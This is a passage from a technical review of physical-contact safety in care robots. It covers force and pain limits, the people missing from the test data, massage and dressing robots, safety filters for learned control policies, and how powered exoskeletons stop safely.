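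A wider contact surface allows more force, but only up to a point. Zanella and colleagues argue that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. In the model that Behrens and Pliske use, the permitted force rises in proportion to the area and then levels off, because pain signals from many nerve endings add up in the spinal cord. A large soft pad can therefore hurt even if no single spot is under much pressure.

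The table does not cover sharp objects. In *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) point out that the ISO data come from blunt contact. To begin filling the gap, they struck pig feet, as stand-ins for human hands, 1,080 times with a wedge, an edge and a thin metal sheet at 1 to 2 metres per second. They recorded 107 skin cuts, 80 from blows at a steep 70 degrees and 27 from blows at 45. They did not test a fork. A feeding arm that approaches at 0.10 metres per second satisfies the formula for a trapped head, but the formula assumes blunt contact.

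### Does a pain limit prevent injury?

The assumption that pain comes before injury went untested for years, until Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2023) checked it on 22 volunteers in *A statistical model to predict the occurrence of blunt impact injuries*. They struck four places on the hand and arm with a pendulum, a little harder each time over several weeks, until a bruise or swelling appeared. They compared the existing pain limits with the impact level at which a quarter of people would be injured. The pain limits gave suitable protection, "albeit not for all body locations".

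In the Mainz study, ten of the 100 volunteers developed minor bruises on the pelvis, thigh or calf from the second round of measurements onwards, even though they had stopped each press as soon as it hurt. The rate was low, at sixteen bruises in 12,047 measurements, but the bruises came after the researchers had returned to the same places. Repeated pressing is normal in a massage, though unlikely in a factory collision.

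Korean researchers have since extended the pain data. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, tested 90 men at 15 body sites. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, struck 37 men on the upper arm and thigh with two differently shaped impactors. The sharper one generally caused pain at a lower force, and the researchers concluded that one limit per body region may not be enough for robots of different shapes. Two impacts reddened the skin, but none left a bruise.

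### People missing from the tests

All of these volunteers were healthy, and most were men. The 37 men in the 2024 study were aged 19 to 32, and the study excluded anyone with diabetes, a nervous-system disorder, or a muscle or bone disease. These exclusions are sensible in an experiment that involves hitting people, but they rule out many people a care robot would touch. DGUV warns that the Mainz results "cannot readily be transferred to sick people".

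The evidence on pain doesn't support lowering every limit for old people by a fixed percentage. *Sex and age differences in mechanical, thermal and wetness perception* reports that older adults felt pain at about 20% less pressure than younger ones on the heel, but needed about 18% more at the base of the spine. In *Age-Related Changes in Pain Perception Are Associated With Altered Functional Connectivity*, older people had higher thresholds at the finger, wrist and shoulder, yet rated the pain as stronger. *Age-associated changes in multimodal pain perception* found practically no difference between the older group (160 newtons) and the younger group (164 newtons).

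Even a consistent result would not show how much force injures a frail person, because pain thresholds measure nerve response and frailty mostly affects skin, blood vessels and bone. An 85-year-old with thin skin and osteoporosis may feel pain at the same force as a 30-year-old but suffer a tear or a fracture with only slightly more force. A higher pain threshold would put them at greater risk, because they would feel the warning later.

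People with reduced sensation, such as those with a spinal cord injury or diabetic nerve damage, may feel no warning pain. The rationale for a pain-based limit then doesn't hold. The limit may still protect them, but nobody has tested whether it does, and asking them to say when it hurts is not a reliable alternative.

Young children are also missing from the data. Zanella and colleagues mention measurements of the energy needed to fracture infant skull specimens, but these mark the point of serious damage and don't establish what contact is safe. A designer whose robot will handle frail people or children has no validated table to use. Halving the adult limit may be prudent, but the factor of two would be a guess and should be documented as one.

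### One table, several readings

Critics of ISO/TS 15066 also object that two competent engineers can apply it to the same robot and reach very different answers. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) trace this to the standard's definitions. Contact is transient in one passage if the body part can recoil, but in another it must also be brief. When a modern robot arm traps a hand against a table and backs off within a fraction of a second, the contact doesn't fit properly as either transient or quasi-static, because the hand can't recoil but the contact is brief.

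A UR10e, a common industrial arm, may move at 1.25 metres per second if the trapped hand is treated as free, but at only 0.28 if it is treated as immovable. Kirschner and colleagues didn't test the higher speed on the hand because they expected forces above 500 newtons, the most their measuring device could take. Treating the hand as immovable was not reliably safe either. A Techman arm moving at the speed that should have produced 280 newtons produced 427 at one position. Against a simulated back, the formula mostly predicted much more force than the device measured.

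Zanella and colleagues find a related fault in how ISO handles clamping. ISO uses a lower force limit for it, but the formula still assumes the body can recoil. For the neck, that formula would let the Panda move at about 0.68 metres per second, while a calculation for a trapped body part gives a limit of 0.28.

The usual defence of a cautious limit is that it is better than none, and this has some merit. Without a table of limits, each manufacturer would decide for itself what counts as a gentle touch, and buyers would have no basis for comparison. An engineer who doesn't know where a robot might hit someone can assume that every contact will trap the person's face, which Zanella and colleagues calculate would slow the robot to between 5 and 7% of its permitted average speed for most of the body. This is wasteful in a factory, but a care robot rarely needs to move as fast.

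This defence works only if the limit is cautious, and it is not cautious for a trapped neck or for a jaw that hurts at half the limit. The limit is best used as a ceiling for accidental blunt contact with a healthy adult, with lower limits wherever the person, tool or position differs from the tests. How software can keep a learned controller under that ceiling is a separate problem.

### When pressing is the purpose

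Massage robots don't fit the table's central assumption that contact is a mistake, because the customer has paid to be pressed. The customer lies on a massage table and can't recoil, so every stroke counts as clamping, and the arm moves slowly enough that the speed formula hardly constrains it. That leaves the force limit, which is 210 newtons for the back. A robot could stay well below that limit and still cause unbearable pain in a sore muscle, or press on one vertebra for ten minutes.

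The onset of pain is also an odd limit for deep-tissue massage, because some people want it to hurt a little. In Han, Park and colleagues' *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (2022), 40 healthy men reported both when pain began and when they could bear no more. Many massages use a force between these two thresholds, and only the person being massaged knows how much they want.

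Aescape, a New York company, lets customers choose how hard its massage robots press. Its tables reached gyms and hotels around 2024. The customer lies face down in close-fitting clothes while cameras scan their body, and software fits a massage routine to the three-dimensional model. Two robot arms with rounded tips then press and slide over the back and legs. Using a screen below the face rest, the customer can raise or lower the pressure during the session, and pause or end it. The company's term "personalisation" covers both the fit to the scanned body and the customer's choice of pressure.

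EMMA, a massage robot from the Singapore company AiTreat, came out of Nanyang Technological University and began treating patients at a traditional Chinese medicine clinic in 2017. It has one arm with a camera and a rotating massage tip. Its developers say its sensors can measure the stiffness of a muscle or tendon, which the robot could use alongside the patient's stated preference to adjust treatment. At the clinic it worked alongside a physician and a human massage therapist, so a trained person could decide who should have the treatment.

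These descriptions come from the developers, and customer satisfaction does not show that the force limits suit frail customers. Neither company appears to have published its maximum force for each body region, the performance level of its stop functions, or figures on how often and why people cut sessions short. It is also unclear how much of either robot's behaviour comes from a trained network and how much from hand-written routines. An independent assessor would need to know this, because a pressure setting with fixed steps is much easier to check than a network that sets the pressure.

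A massage arm should lift clear of the body before it locks. If its brakes lock in mid-stroke, it keeps pressing, and presses harder each time the person breathes in. A person lying face down can't easily push it off. A pause should also lift the arm clear, unless the customer has asked for a sustained hold. An on-screen pause button relies on the software that runs the massage. An emergency stop has to work when that software has failed, and the customer has to be able to reach it without looking.

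### When not to massage at all

Massage therapists learn a list of contraindications, conditions that make it unsafe to massage a person or part of the body. The standard example is a blood clot in a deep vein of the calf, because pressing on it can break it loose and send it to the lungs. ISO's limit for the lower leg is 130 newtons, but massaging that calf with even 20 newtons would be a mistake, and no lower force limit would make it safe.

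Other items on the list change how much harm a given force does. People who take blood thinners bruise easily, and someone with severe osteoporosis can break a rib under pressure that other people enjoy. Fever, infected skin and recent surgery are reasons to wait. Therapists also avoid pressing on the front of the neck, even when the client likes firm pressure.

A therapist learns much of this before touching anyone, by asking and looking. A swollen, warm calf can be a sign of a blood clot, and is enough to call off a leg massage. A robot can ask the same questions on a screen, but people with a clot often don't know they have one, and a camera that measures the shape of a leg through clothing can't detect warmth. In such cases the stop condition has to apply before the first stroke, so a force sensor can't trigger it, and restarting may require a doctor's agreement.

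A stored pressure setting can become unsafe when a customer's health changes. If a robot saved a customer's preference for strong pressure last month, it will offer the same setting even if the customer has since started taking blood thinners. The robot should ask about health at each visit before it reuses the setting.

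## How is a force limit imposed on a learned policy?

Engineers must build a force limit into a learned policy's training or into the software that carries out its commands. Dressing is a good case for comparing these methods. The robot grips a sleeve at its shoulder opening and pulls it up the person's arm. If the cloth catches on the elbow, a policy trained to make progress may keep pulling, and each further centimetre tightens the sleeve around the joint. This can happen without the gripper touching the person, so keeping the gripper away from the body doesn't prevent it.

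Engineers can discourage high forces during training with a penalty or a constraint. They can also limit force while the robot is in use, by checking each command before it reaches the motors or by making the arm yield. Training only changes how often the policy commands too much force, so blocking a particular command requires a safeguard that operates during use.

### Penalties in the training reward

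In reinforcement learning, a policy tries out actions, usually in simulation, and a training program gives each one a score called the reward. Over many attempts, the policy shifts towards actions that earn more. The simplest way to include a force limit is to subtract points for exceeding it:

$$r=\text{progress}-w\,\max(0,\;F-F_{\max})$$

The penalty subtracts *w* points from the reward for each newton above the limit. If *w* is 1 and getting a sleeve past the elbow adds 10 points, the policy scores higher by exceeding the limit by 5 newtons to finish the task than by stopping short. Raising *w* makes such violations rarer, but if it is too high, the policy may avoid the person altogether. A penalty therefore does not guarantee that any single contact will stay within the limit.

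A penalty can still reduce excessive force considerably. In *ContactRL* (Mulkana, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a robot arm picks small objects such as screws out of a person's open palm, so some contact with the hand is hard to avoid. When the reward covered only reaching the object, 52% of simulated runs exceeded the limit of 50 newtons. Adding a penalty for force cut this to 13%. The final reward gave force more weight and added terms for smooth motion and for smaller steps near the hand. With it, 0.2% of runs exceeded the limit and about 87% succeeded.

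The policy can still exceed the limit despite the force term. During contact, the term equals 50 minus the force in newtons, so each additional newton lowers the reward by the same amount above the limit as below it. The final version doubles this term. A 200-newton contact that lasts one time step therefore subtracts 300 points, while reaching the object adds 500.

A high success rate doesn't show that a force penalty has worked. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) warns that a bathing policy may reach the right part of the body while pressing too hard. The humanoid in *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* succeeded in 31 of 50 real trials of hugs, handshakes and similar interactions. The paper's simulated tests scored whether the intended contact took place, so a hug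 could pass even if it was dangerously hard.

### Constraints during training

Constrained training replaces the fixed price with one that adjusts itself. The designer sets a budget *d* for some cost *C*, such as the force on the person, and the training program looks for the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\;\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C]-d\big)$$

*R* is the total reward and λ is the weight on the force cost. λ rises while the average cost is above the limit, so force counts more heavily against the policy, and falls once the average cost is below the limit. If training succeeds, the policy earns as much reward as it can while keeping its average cost within the limit.

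A policy can stay within a budget for average force and still make a dangerous contact. Ninety-nine contacts at 2 newtons and one at 200 average just under 4 newtons, which is within a budget of 5. The designer could instead cap the share of contacts that exceed the force limit, but any cap above zero permits some. With either budget, the policy can be relied on to stay within it only in situations like those in training.

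Mulkana and colleagues compared their policy, ContactRL, with two constrained methods. Constrained Policy Optimization had a lower average force than ContactRL (6.1 newtons against 9.9), but its forces varied about three times as much, and it broke the limit in 2.4% of runs, against 0.2% for ContactRL. SAC-Lagrangian, which uses an adjustable penalty weight like λ, matched ContactRL's violation rate but succeeded in only 56% of runs. The comparison covered a single task, so it doesn't show that penalties generally work better than constraints.

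### Predicting the force of each movement

Dressing poses a further difficulty because simulators model the forces between cloth and a body poorly. A policy may learn the wrong things about force in simulation. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, therefore trained one network in simulation as a policy that chooses movements from camera data alone, and a separate network on real people to predict the force each movement would cause.

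At every step, the robot goes through the same routine:

1. The software samples a set of possible movements, about nine in ten from the policy and the rest at random.
2. For each one, the predictor estimates the force at the next step from the camera's three-dimensional image, the last five force readings and the movement itself.
3. The software discards every movement with a predicted force above 5.4 newtons.
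4. The robot makes the remaining movement to which the policy gives the highest probability.

This takes 0.065 seconds on average. The researchers chose 5.4 newtons, a level they thought would be comfortable, based on the forces in earlier successful trials. It is far below the pain-based limits in the previous section.

The predictor was trained on 264 dressing trials with 11 people. The system was then tested on ten others in 240 trials, some of which used two versions without the filter. Everyone held their arm still. On average, the sleeve covered 81% of the arm with the filter and 71% without it. The average excess over the force limit was 0.089 newtons with the filter, compared with 0.34 to 0.39 without it. The filter probably improved the dressing because high force often means that the cloth has snagged, so avoiding it also kept the sleeve moving.

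Some forces still exceeded the limit, partly because in 4.028% of time steps none of the sampled movements passed the check, and the robot made the one with the lowest predicted force anyway. That amounts to about two seconds of a 50-second trial. Drawing more samples helps only if a permitted movement exists.

The other reason is prediction error. On new people, the predictions were off by only 0.048 newtons on average, but most steps are uneventful, so errors during a snag could still be large. Setting the filter's threshold a little below the true limit would allow for ordinary errors.

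The average excess has the same weakness. If one step in a hundred reached 14.3 newtons and the rest stayed within the limit, the average excess would also be 0.089. The researchers ended a trial only when the force exceeded 15 newtons, so that step would not have stopped the robot.

In a separate simulation, Sun and colleagues compared the predictor with policies trained on both vision and force. The filtered policy covered 74% of the arm, compared with 58% for a policy with a force penalty and 52% for one with a constraint. Those two policies also exceeded the force limit by more than the filtered policy did. They needed about 8,000 training runs in the test environment, while the predictor needed 225. Thousands of runs with real people would be impractical, which is a strong argument for learning the force separately.

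### Dressing an arm that moves

The 2023 system depended on the arm staying where the camera had seen it before the sleeve covered it. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by members of the same research group, removed that requirement. Its policy receives camera data for only the visible part of the arm. The measured force also goes directly into the policy's network, where it scales and shifts the features extracted from the camera data. A sudden rise in force can therefore change the next movement even when cloth hides the elbow.

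They then continued the policy's training on 192 real trials in which eight people moved their arms. The reward combined dressing progress with a force penalty:

$$r_{\text{force}}=-\min\!\left(1,\frac{F}{8}\right)^{2}$$

The force penalty stops growing at 8 newtons, a level that 95% of the forces in the data stayed below. A pull of 16 newtons therefore reduces the reward no more than a pull of 8 newtons does. The penalty also has a weight of only 0.1 in a total reward that runs from −1 to 1, so a little extra progress can outweigh it.

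The final study had 12 participants aged 21 to 39 and 264 trials, 168 of them with the new policy. Participants waved, scratched their heads, used a phone or improvised while the robot pulled one of two new garments onto their arm. Both garments had long, narrow sleeves that didn't stretch. With the new policy, the garment covered an average of 85% of the whole arm and 74% of the upper arm. Participants generally agreed that the force was appropriate, but Hao and colleagues don't report how often or how far the force exceeded a limit in these trials.

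The policy did worst when people lowered their arm. The sleeve then covered only 60% of the whole arm and 40% of the upper arm. The garment hid almost the entire arm from the camera, and some participants pulled the sleeve and the gripper down with considerable force. The training garments were wide or stretchy, so training probably included few such pulls. Someone trying to get out of the sleeve would probably move in much the same way.

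In simulation with moving arms, the new policy covered 64% of the upper arm. The 2023 method covered 37%, and a policy without a force filter covered 36%. Hao and colleagues explain that predicting the force of the next step works less well when the arm's future position is unknown.

The successor dresses moving arms better, but it no longer checks each movement against a limit. The study's remaining safeguards were a compliant controller and a rule that ended the trial above 18 newtons. The policy also took about a second per step, so a person could move a long way before its next decision. *Dressing in Motion* reports an 89% success rate over 252 trials with moving arms, but its safety threshold was 120 newtons on the tool. That threshold may catch a serious collision, but a sleeve can hurt someone's elbow at a much lower force.

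### Control barrier functions

A safety filter can also use an explicit equation in place of a learned prediction. A control barrier function, *h*, measures how much room is left before the robot reaches a limit. It is positive inside the limit, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows a command *u* in state *x* only if

$$\dot h(x,u)\;\ge\;-\alpha\,h(x)$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the margin changes and α is a positive constant. The margin is allowed to shrink quickly far from the limit, only slowly close to it, and not at all once the margin is zero. A robot that starts inside the limit therefore stays inside it.

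In each control cycle, the filter looks for the permitted command closest to the policy's own:

$$\min_u\;\|u-u_{\text{policy}}\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u)\ge-\alpha\,h(x)$$

*Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) explains that the designer of the filter doesn't need to know how the main controller works. That makes the method attractive for neural networks. But the guarantee requires an accurate model of the robot, good sensor readings, fast enough updates, and at least one permitted command at all times.

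Contact force is awkward to use for *h*, because predicting how it will change requires a model of the cloth and the body. Engineers often limit the robot's kinetic energy instead. In ContactRL, the budget is 0.30 joules and the moving mass is 0.93 kg, so

$$h=0.30-\tfrac12(0.93)v^2$$

Suppose the gripper is moving straight towards a hand, and the policy keeps commanding an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The inequality then limits the acceleration to *αh*/(*mv*). The table shows the acceleration the filter lets through when α is 5 per second, a value chosen for illustration.

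| Speed (m/s) | Energy (J) | Margin *h* (J) | Highest permitted acceleration (m/s²) | Acceleration after the filter (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.074 | 0.226 | 3.03 | 2.00 |
| 0.60 | 0.167 | 0.133 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.70 | 0.228 | 0.072 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.80 | 0.298 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.377 | −0.077 | −0.46 | −0.46 |

The filter leaves the command unchanged at 0.40 metres per second and removes almost all of the acceleration by 0.80. In the last row, the robot is already over the limit, perhaps because something pushed it, and the filter makes it brake. ContactRL uses a simpler version that scales any commanded speed above about 0.80 metres per second down to that limit, so a command of 1.2 would become 0.80 in the same direction.

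Mulkana and colleagues argue that this energy limit keeps the contact force below 50 newtons. That doesn't follow without an assumption about stiffness, because the filter guarantees only the energy limit, and the force also depends on what the robot hits. If a trapped body part absorbed all 0.30 joules and were as stiff as ISO assumes for the face (75 newtons per millimetre), the peak force would be √(2 × 0.30 × 75,000), or about 212 newtons. The force would stay under 50 newtons only if the contact stiffness were below about 4 newtons per millimetre.

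The forces measured on the real robot were much lower. Twelve healthy people each offered the robot five objects in two hand positions, repeating each combination three times, for a total of 360 handovers. The force stayed below 10 newtons in every trial and below 7 newtons in 95% of them. The filter was always active, so it's unclear from these trials how much the training contributed to the low forces.

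In a separate test without handovers, only half of the arm's reaches ended within 1 cm of the target. The researchers attributed this partly to the filter, which suppresses late corrections. During the handovers, some participants moved their hands slightly to help the robot, which a person with paralysis might be unable to do.

A limit on total energy can also slow the robot when it should be backing away. In *Safe and Effective Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Directional Kinetic Energy Limitation*, Zanella, Roozing and Califano (2026) avoid this by limiting only the energy of motion towards an expected contact. With the same energy limit, their robot's hand reached about four times the peak speed that a total-energy filter allowed. This suits a feeding arm that must withdraw quickly from the mouth, but it depends on predicting the direction of contact correctly. If someone leans in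 from the side, the filter may limit motion in the wrong direction.

### Making the arm yield

With a compliant controller, engineers can cap the steady force by capping both the stiffness and the distance to the target. The cap doesn't apply to the force of the first impact, and it no longer holds if the policy can raise the stiffness without limit.

*A Contact-Safe Reinforcement Learning Framework for Contact-Rich Robot Manipulation* (Zhu, Kang and Chen, 2022) describes a policy that sets the stiffness, about 60 times a second, for a controller that runs about 1,000 times a second. The researchers trained the policy to wipe a whiteboard, then put an unfamiliar object, a plastic water bottle, on the board. The policy sent the arm sideways into the bottle. An ordinary controller pressed on the bottle with nearly three times as much force as theirs did.

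Their controller estimates outside forces by comparing the arm's actual momentum with the momentum its motors should have produced. It then subtracts the force measured at the hand, so any remaining force indicates unexpected contact elsewhere on the arm. This partly separates task forces from collisions. A bathing robot could press with its sponge and still detect its elbow pushing into someone's ribs, but it couldn't tell from this calculation whether the person wants the sponge's pressure.

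A humanoid may touch someone with its hands, elbows and shoulders at once. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, trained a Unitree G1 to move as if springs and dampers were pulling these points towards a target posture. They capped each pull *f* at an adjustable threshold τ:

$$f_{\text{limited}}=\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|f\|}\right)f$$

When the threshold τ is 10 newtons, a 40-newton pull is reduced to 10 newtons in the same direction. The user can set τ anywhere from 5 to 15 newtons without retraining the policy, because it was trained with varying thresholds and receives the current one as an input.

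The force cap applies to the model that the policy learned to imitate. On the real robot, the policy sends target positions to ordinary joint controllers, so how well the limit holds depends on how closely the policy imitates the model. When Lu and colleagues set the limit to 10 newtons and pushed the robot's wrist with a force gauge, the effective range was 5 to 15 newtons. Two comparison policies resisted until the push peaked at about 25 and 51 newtons. Lu and colleagues also report occasional overshoots of 1 to 3 newtons, which they attribute to differences between simulation and reality.

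The robot then hugged a mannequin fitted with pressure sensors, first in the right position and then out of place. The policy kept the forces bounded both times, while the comparison policies pressed harder or couldn't sustain the hug. In a simulation of someone trying to break free, the robot's hand settled at about 10 newtons of resistance, compared with more than 20 for a policy trained without outside forces. But the threshold applies to each point separately, so six points at 10 newtons could add up to 60, which may be too much for a frail person to push away.

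### Different limits for different parts of the body

During a bed bath, a robot may have to lean its forearm on someone's abdomen to wipe their far arm. Reducing the force on the abdomen can then increase the force on the shoulder. *PrioriTouch* (Madan, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives each body part its own force limit and lets the robot learn which limits to prioritize when they conflict.

They started with a survey of 98 people aged 32 to 77, half of whom reported a disability. Participants marked where they would accept a robot's touch on a drawing with 37 body regions. The limit for each body part *b* is

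$$f_{\max}(b)=0.7\times f_{\text{pain}}(b)\times S(b)$$

where *f*<sub>pain</sub> is a published pain limit and *S* is how often people chose that part, relative to the most popular one. If the pain limit is 100 newtons and people chose the part half as often as the favourite, the robot's limit is 35. Willingness to be touched isn't a measure of how much force feels comfortable, so the formula is a rough starting point. It does err on the cautious side, since it can only lower the pain limit. Data from real care, such as the movements and forces that *High Fidelity Capture, Reconstruction, and Transfer of Human Demonstrations for Robot-Assisted Bathing* (2026) recorded while people bathed others, could provide a better one.

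The controller meets the top-ranked goal first, then uses whatever freedom of movement remains for the next, and so on down the ranking. If the person says "my stomach hurts a bit", the robot lowers the force limit for the abdomen and retracts. It then tests new rankings on a simulated copy of the person and resumes with the best one. The pause lasted 52 seconds on average and fell to about 30 seconds as the robot's estimates improved.

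Eight people without visible mobility limitations tried the system, and seven preferred it to a method that simply reordered the limits whenever the robot broke one. But their average ratings of the two hardly differed for safety (4.65 against 4.59 out of 5) or comfort (4.82 against 4.65). In simulated bathing, the system broke the force limits significantly less often than the reordering method or a fixed ranking of the limits.

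A robot that ranks its limits may break the lower ones, which is acceptable for limits that protect comfort but not for those that prevent injury. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* treats safety tasks as strict and ranks only the softer goals. PrioriTouch also has a weak restart rule, because the robot resumes when its calculation is finished, whether or not the person has agreed to continue.

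### When no permitted movement is left

Any strict limit can leave the robot with no permitted action. A sleeve may be so tight around a bent elbow that pulling, holding still and turning the gripper would all exceed 5.4 newtons. A barrier function may demand more braking than the motors can deliver. *Safety-Critical Adaptive Impedance Control via Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions* (Lawan, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats the motors' torque limits as soft so that its filter can still find an answer when the requirements conflict. But a motor can't exceed its maximum torque, so the robot may be unable to carry out the calculated command.

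If no available movement is predicted to stay within the force limit, a robot can choose the one with the lowest predicted force, as the 2023 dressing robot did. This keeps the session going but abandons the limit, and it relies on the predictor in a situation that may be unlike its training data. A robot with a strict limit has to stop instead.

*Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (Li, Figueroa and colleagues, 2021) describes a dressing planner that lets the robot touch the person as long as any impact would be gentle, because a robot that had to avoid the arm completely could never dress it. If the planner finds no acceptable path, a recovery controller holds the robot in place. The safety guarantee assumes that a person who is safe when the robot stops will remain safe while it stands still.

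That assumption can fail when a person's arm is halfway into a sleeve. If the person pulls back 8 cm while the gripper stays still, and the cloth stretches like a spring with a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre, the pull reaches 16 newtons. That is above the force at which Sun and colleagues ended their trials. Li and colleagues allow other recovery controllers, such as one that supports only the robot arm's own weight, provided that the same assumption holds.

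A dressing robot should therefore stop pulling and let its arm yield. If the cloth stays tight, the robot can move its gripper back towards the person's hand, or open the gripper. Letting go is a good last resort because this robot, unlike one lifting a patient, isn't holding anybody up. No movement passed the check in about one step in 25, so ending the session the first time this happens would interrupt many people needlessly. The robot could first retreat a short way, then stop fully if the problem persists or the measured force reaches a second, higher limit. That limit should use the force sensor directly, so that it still works when the predictor is wrong. Before the robot pulls again, the cloth should be slack, the camera should have found the person's arm, and the person should have agreed to continue.

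## How does a powered exoskeleton stop while someone is strapped into it?

Straps and cuffs hold an exoskeleton to the wearer's limbs until somebody undoes them, so it can't let go as a last resort the way a dressing robot can by opening its gripper. Its motors apply torque, a turning force measured in newton-metres, directly to the wearer's hips, knees or elbows. Limiting the device's approach speed gives no protection because it is already touching the wearer.

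Limiting an exoskeleton's contact force does little to prevent falls. If a hip motor produces 12 newton-metres, a cuff 30 cm down the thigh presses with 40 newtons, far less than the 130 newtons that ISO allows on the lower leg. But those 40 newtons can trip the wearer if they push the thigh forward just as the wearer is trying to put that foot down. Suddenly removing the torque can also cause a fall if the wearer was relying on it.

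### Assisting the wearer or carrying them

The right way to stop depends on whether the wearer can stand without the device. *Learning Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy via Predictive Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (Park, Song and Kang, 2026) describes a hip exoskeleton for people who can. It weighs 4.5 kg and produces up to 18 newton-metres at each hip, a fraction of what a healthy adult's hip muscles produce. The wearer can usually overpower a wrong torque, and if the power fails, they can keep walking with its extra weight. A category 0 stop, which cuts the power at once, is therefore reasonable.

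For someone with paralysed legs, the same stop could cause a fall. A clearance file from the US medical device regulator (FDA, 2025) describes how two rehabilitation exoskeletons handle this. When EksoNR loses power, its knees lock and its hips swing free, as in an ordinary leg brace. The wearer can then stand on straight legs with a walker, crutches or a cane, and the approved users all have reasonable strength in at least one arm. Locking works less well if a knee is bent in mid-step.

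The other device, Atalante X, balances itself with 12 powered joints, so the wearer needs no crutches. Its approved users include people with spinal cord injuries as high as the neck, many of whom couldn't catch themselves in a fall. The file lists no built-in response to power failure and requires an external safety system instead. In April 2025 the manufacturer, Wandercraft, warned that the exoskeleton could lose its balance sideways and drop the patient. According to FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025), the company told trained operators to keep at least one hand on the handles throughout each session. FDA attributed the problem to use error, but the remedy shows that the safe state depends heavily on someone standing next to the machine.

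ReWalk, which people with spinal cord injuries also use at home, takes a third approach. An FDA summary republished by Innolitics describes a "graceful collapse", in which the device lowers the wearer if it loses power or balance. ReWalk also checks itself at startup, limits its joint angles in software and switches to manual control if the main computer fails. Without angle limits, a knee motor could push the joint past straight, and a strapped-in wearer couldn't move the leg out of the way.

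### Training a controller on a simulated walker

Two 2024 papers in *Nature* established the main ways to use learning in exoskeletons. Luo and colleagues trained a hip controller entirely in simulation, using short motion-capture recordings to guide the simulated walker, and reported that it substantially reduced the energy people used. Molinaro and colleagues trained a network to estimate the torque the wearer's joints were producing, and had the exoskeleton add a fraction of that torque.

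Park and colleagues follow the first approach but don't use motion-capture recordings. Their policy first learns to make a simulated person with 90 muscles walk unaided at different speeds and on different slopes. It then also controls the hip motors, with torque capped at 12 newton-metres. The reward favours walking at the target speed with little muscle effort, and penalises falls and abrupt changes in torque.

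This policy relies on information that no real exoskeleton has, such as the force in every muscle, so the researchers trained a smaller network to reproduce its torques using one sensor on each thigh that measures how fast the leg is rotating. The network uses the last 0.95 seconds of readings and updates its output 100 times a second. After a restart, it needs nearly a second of new readings before its input is complete.

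On the real exoskeleton, the researchers scaled the torque to the wearer's weight, smoothed it with a filter and limited how much the command could change at each update. Five healthy people then walked on a treadmill at 0.7 to 1.5 metres per second, on the level and on 5-degree slopes. The torque pattern over each step matched the simulation closely uphill (correlation 0.98) but less well downhill (0.66).

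The human tests show that the controller behaves on hardware mostly as it did in simulation. They weren't designed to show a benefit to the wearer, and the simulation predicted only a modest one, with average muscle activity falling by 1.1% on level ground and 3.4% uphill. Park and colleagues also caution that they haven't validated the controller for irregular movements, which include sudden halts and stumbles.

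### Estimating the wearer's own torque

Molinaro's approach is useful for stopping because the assistance fades by itself if the wearer stops pushing and the network detects the change. But training the network requires motion capture and force plates to calculate the torque that people's joints produce, and any error in the network's estimate directly affects the assistance.

Molinaro and colleagues reduced the effect of errors in the torque estimate by applying only 15 to 20% of the estimated torque. An estimate that is 20 newton-metres too high therefore adds 3 to 4 newton-metres to the applied torque. If the estimate has the wrong sign, the exoskeleton still pushes the wrong way, but more gently.

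Hoang, Berret and colleagues (2026), in *General Performance Guarantee for Human Torque Estimation-Based Task-Agnostic Assistive Exoskeleton Control*, add a dead zone, a range of small estimates for which the exoskeleton gives no assistance. If the estimated torque is $\hat\tau_h$ and the threshold is *T*, the exoskeleton applies

$$\tau_r=\begin{cases}\hat\tau_h-\operatorname{sign}(\hat\tau_h)\,T & \text{if } |\hat\tau_h|\ge T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

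With a threshold of 8 newton-metres, the exoskeleton provides no assistance when it estimates the wearer's torque at 6, and provides 2 newton-metres when it estimates 10. If the estimate is 10 but the wearer is really producing 3 newton-metres in the estimated direction, applying the full 10 would overwhelm them, while 2 is a modest help.

Hoang and colleagues call assistance "matched" if it acts in the same direction as the wearer's torque and is no larger. It is "reversed" if it opposes the wearer and "excessive" if it is larger than the wearer's own torque. Whenever the estimate is wrong by no more than *T*, the assistance is matched, because subtracting *T* removes at least as much as the error could have added. They set *T* to twice an upper bound on the average size of the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, this gives

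$$P(\text{matched})\;\ge\;2\,\Phi\!\left(2\sqrt{2/\pi}\right)-1\;\approx\;0.89$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At least 89% of the assistance is then matched.

The bound on the average error comes from learning theory and holds only with a chosen probability. It also assumes that the training samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the data the network sees in use. Neither assumption fully holds for a moving arm, because successive readings from one movement resemble each other, and in the live tests the network learned from one task but had to assist with four others.

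The assumption about the shape of the errors has better support, since errors from 17 people's recordings looked close to normal. If the errors aren't centred on zero, a more general formula in the paper lowers the guarantee to about 78% at the same threshold. The method did better than either figure on the 17 recordings, where the assistance was matched at least 97% of the time for every person, joint and network. The remaining 3% amounts to nearly two seconds in every minute, and the guarantee doesn't limit how large a wrong torque can be.

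Five healthy people used the method on an arm exoskeleton. With it, their muscle activity was 8.9% lower than when the exoskeleton only followed their movements, and 6.0% lower than when it applied the full estimate. The larger assistance had apparently made them spend effort resisting it.

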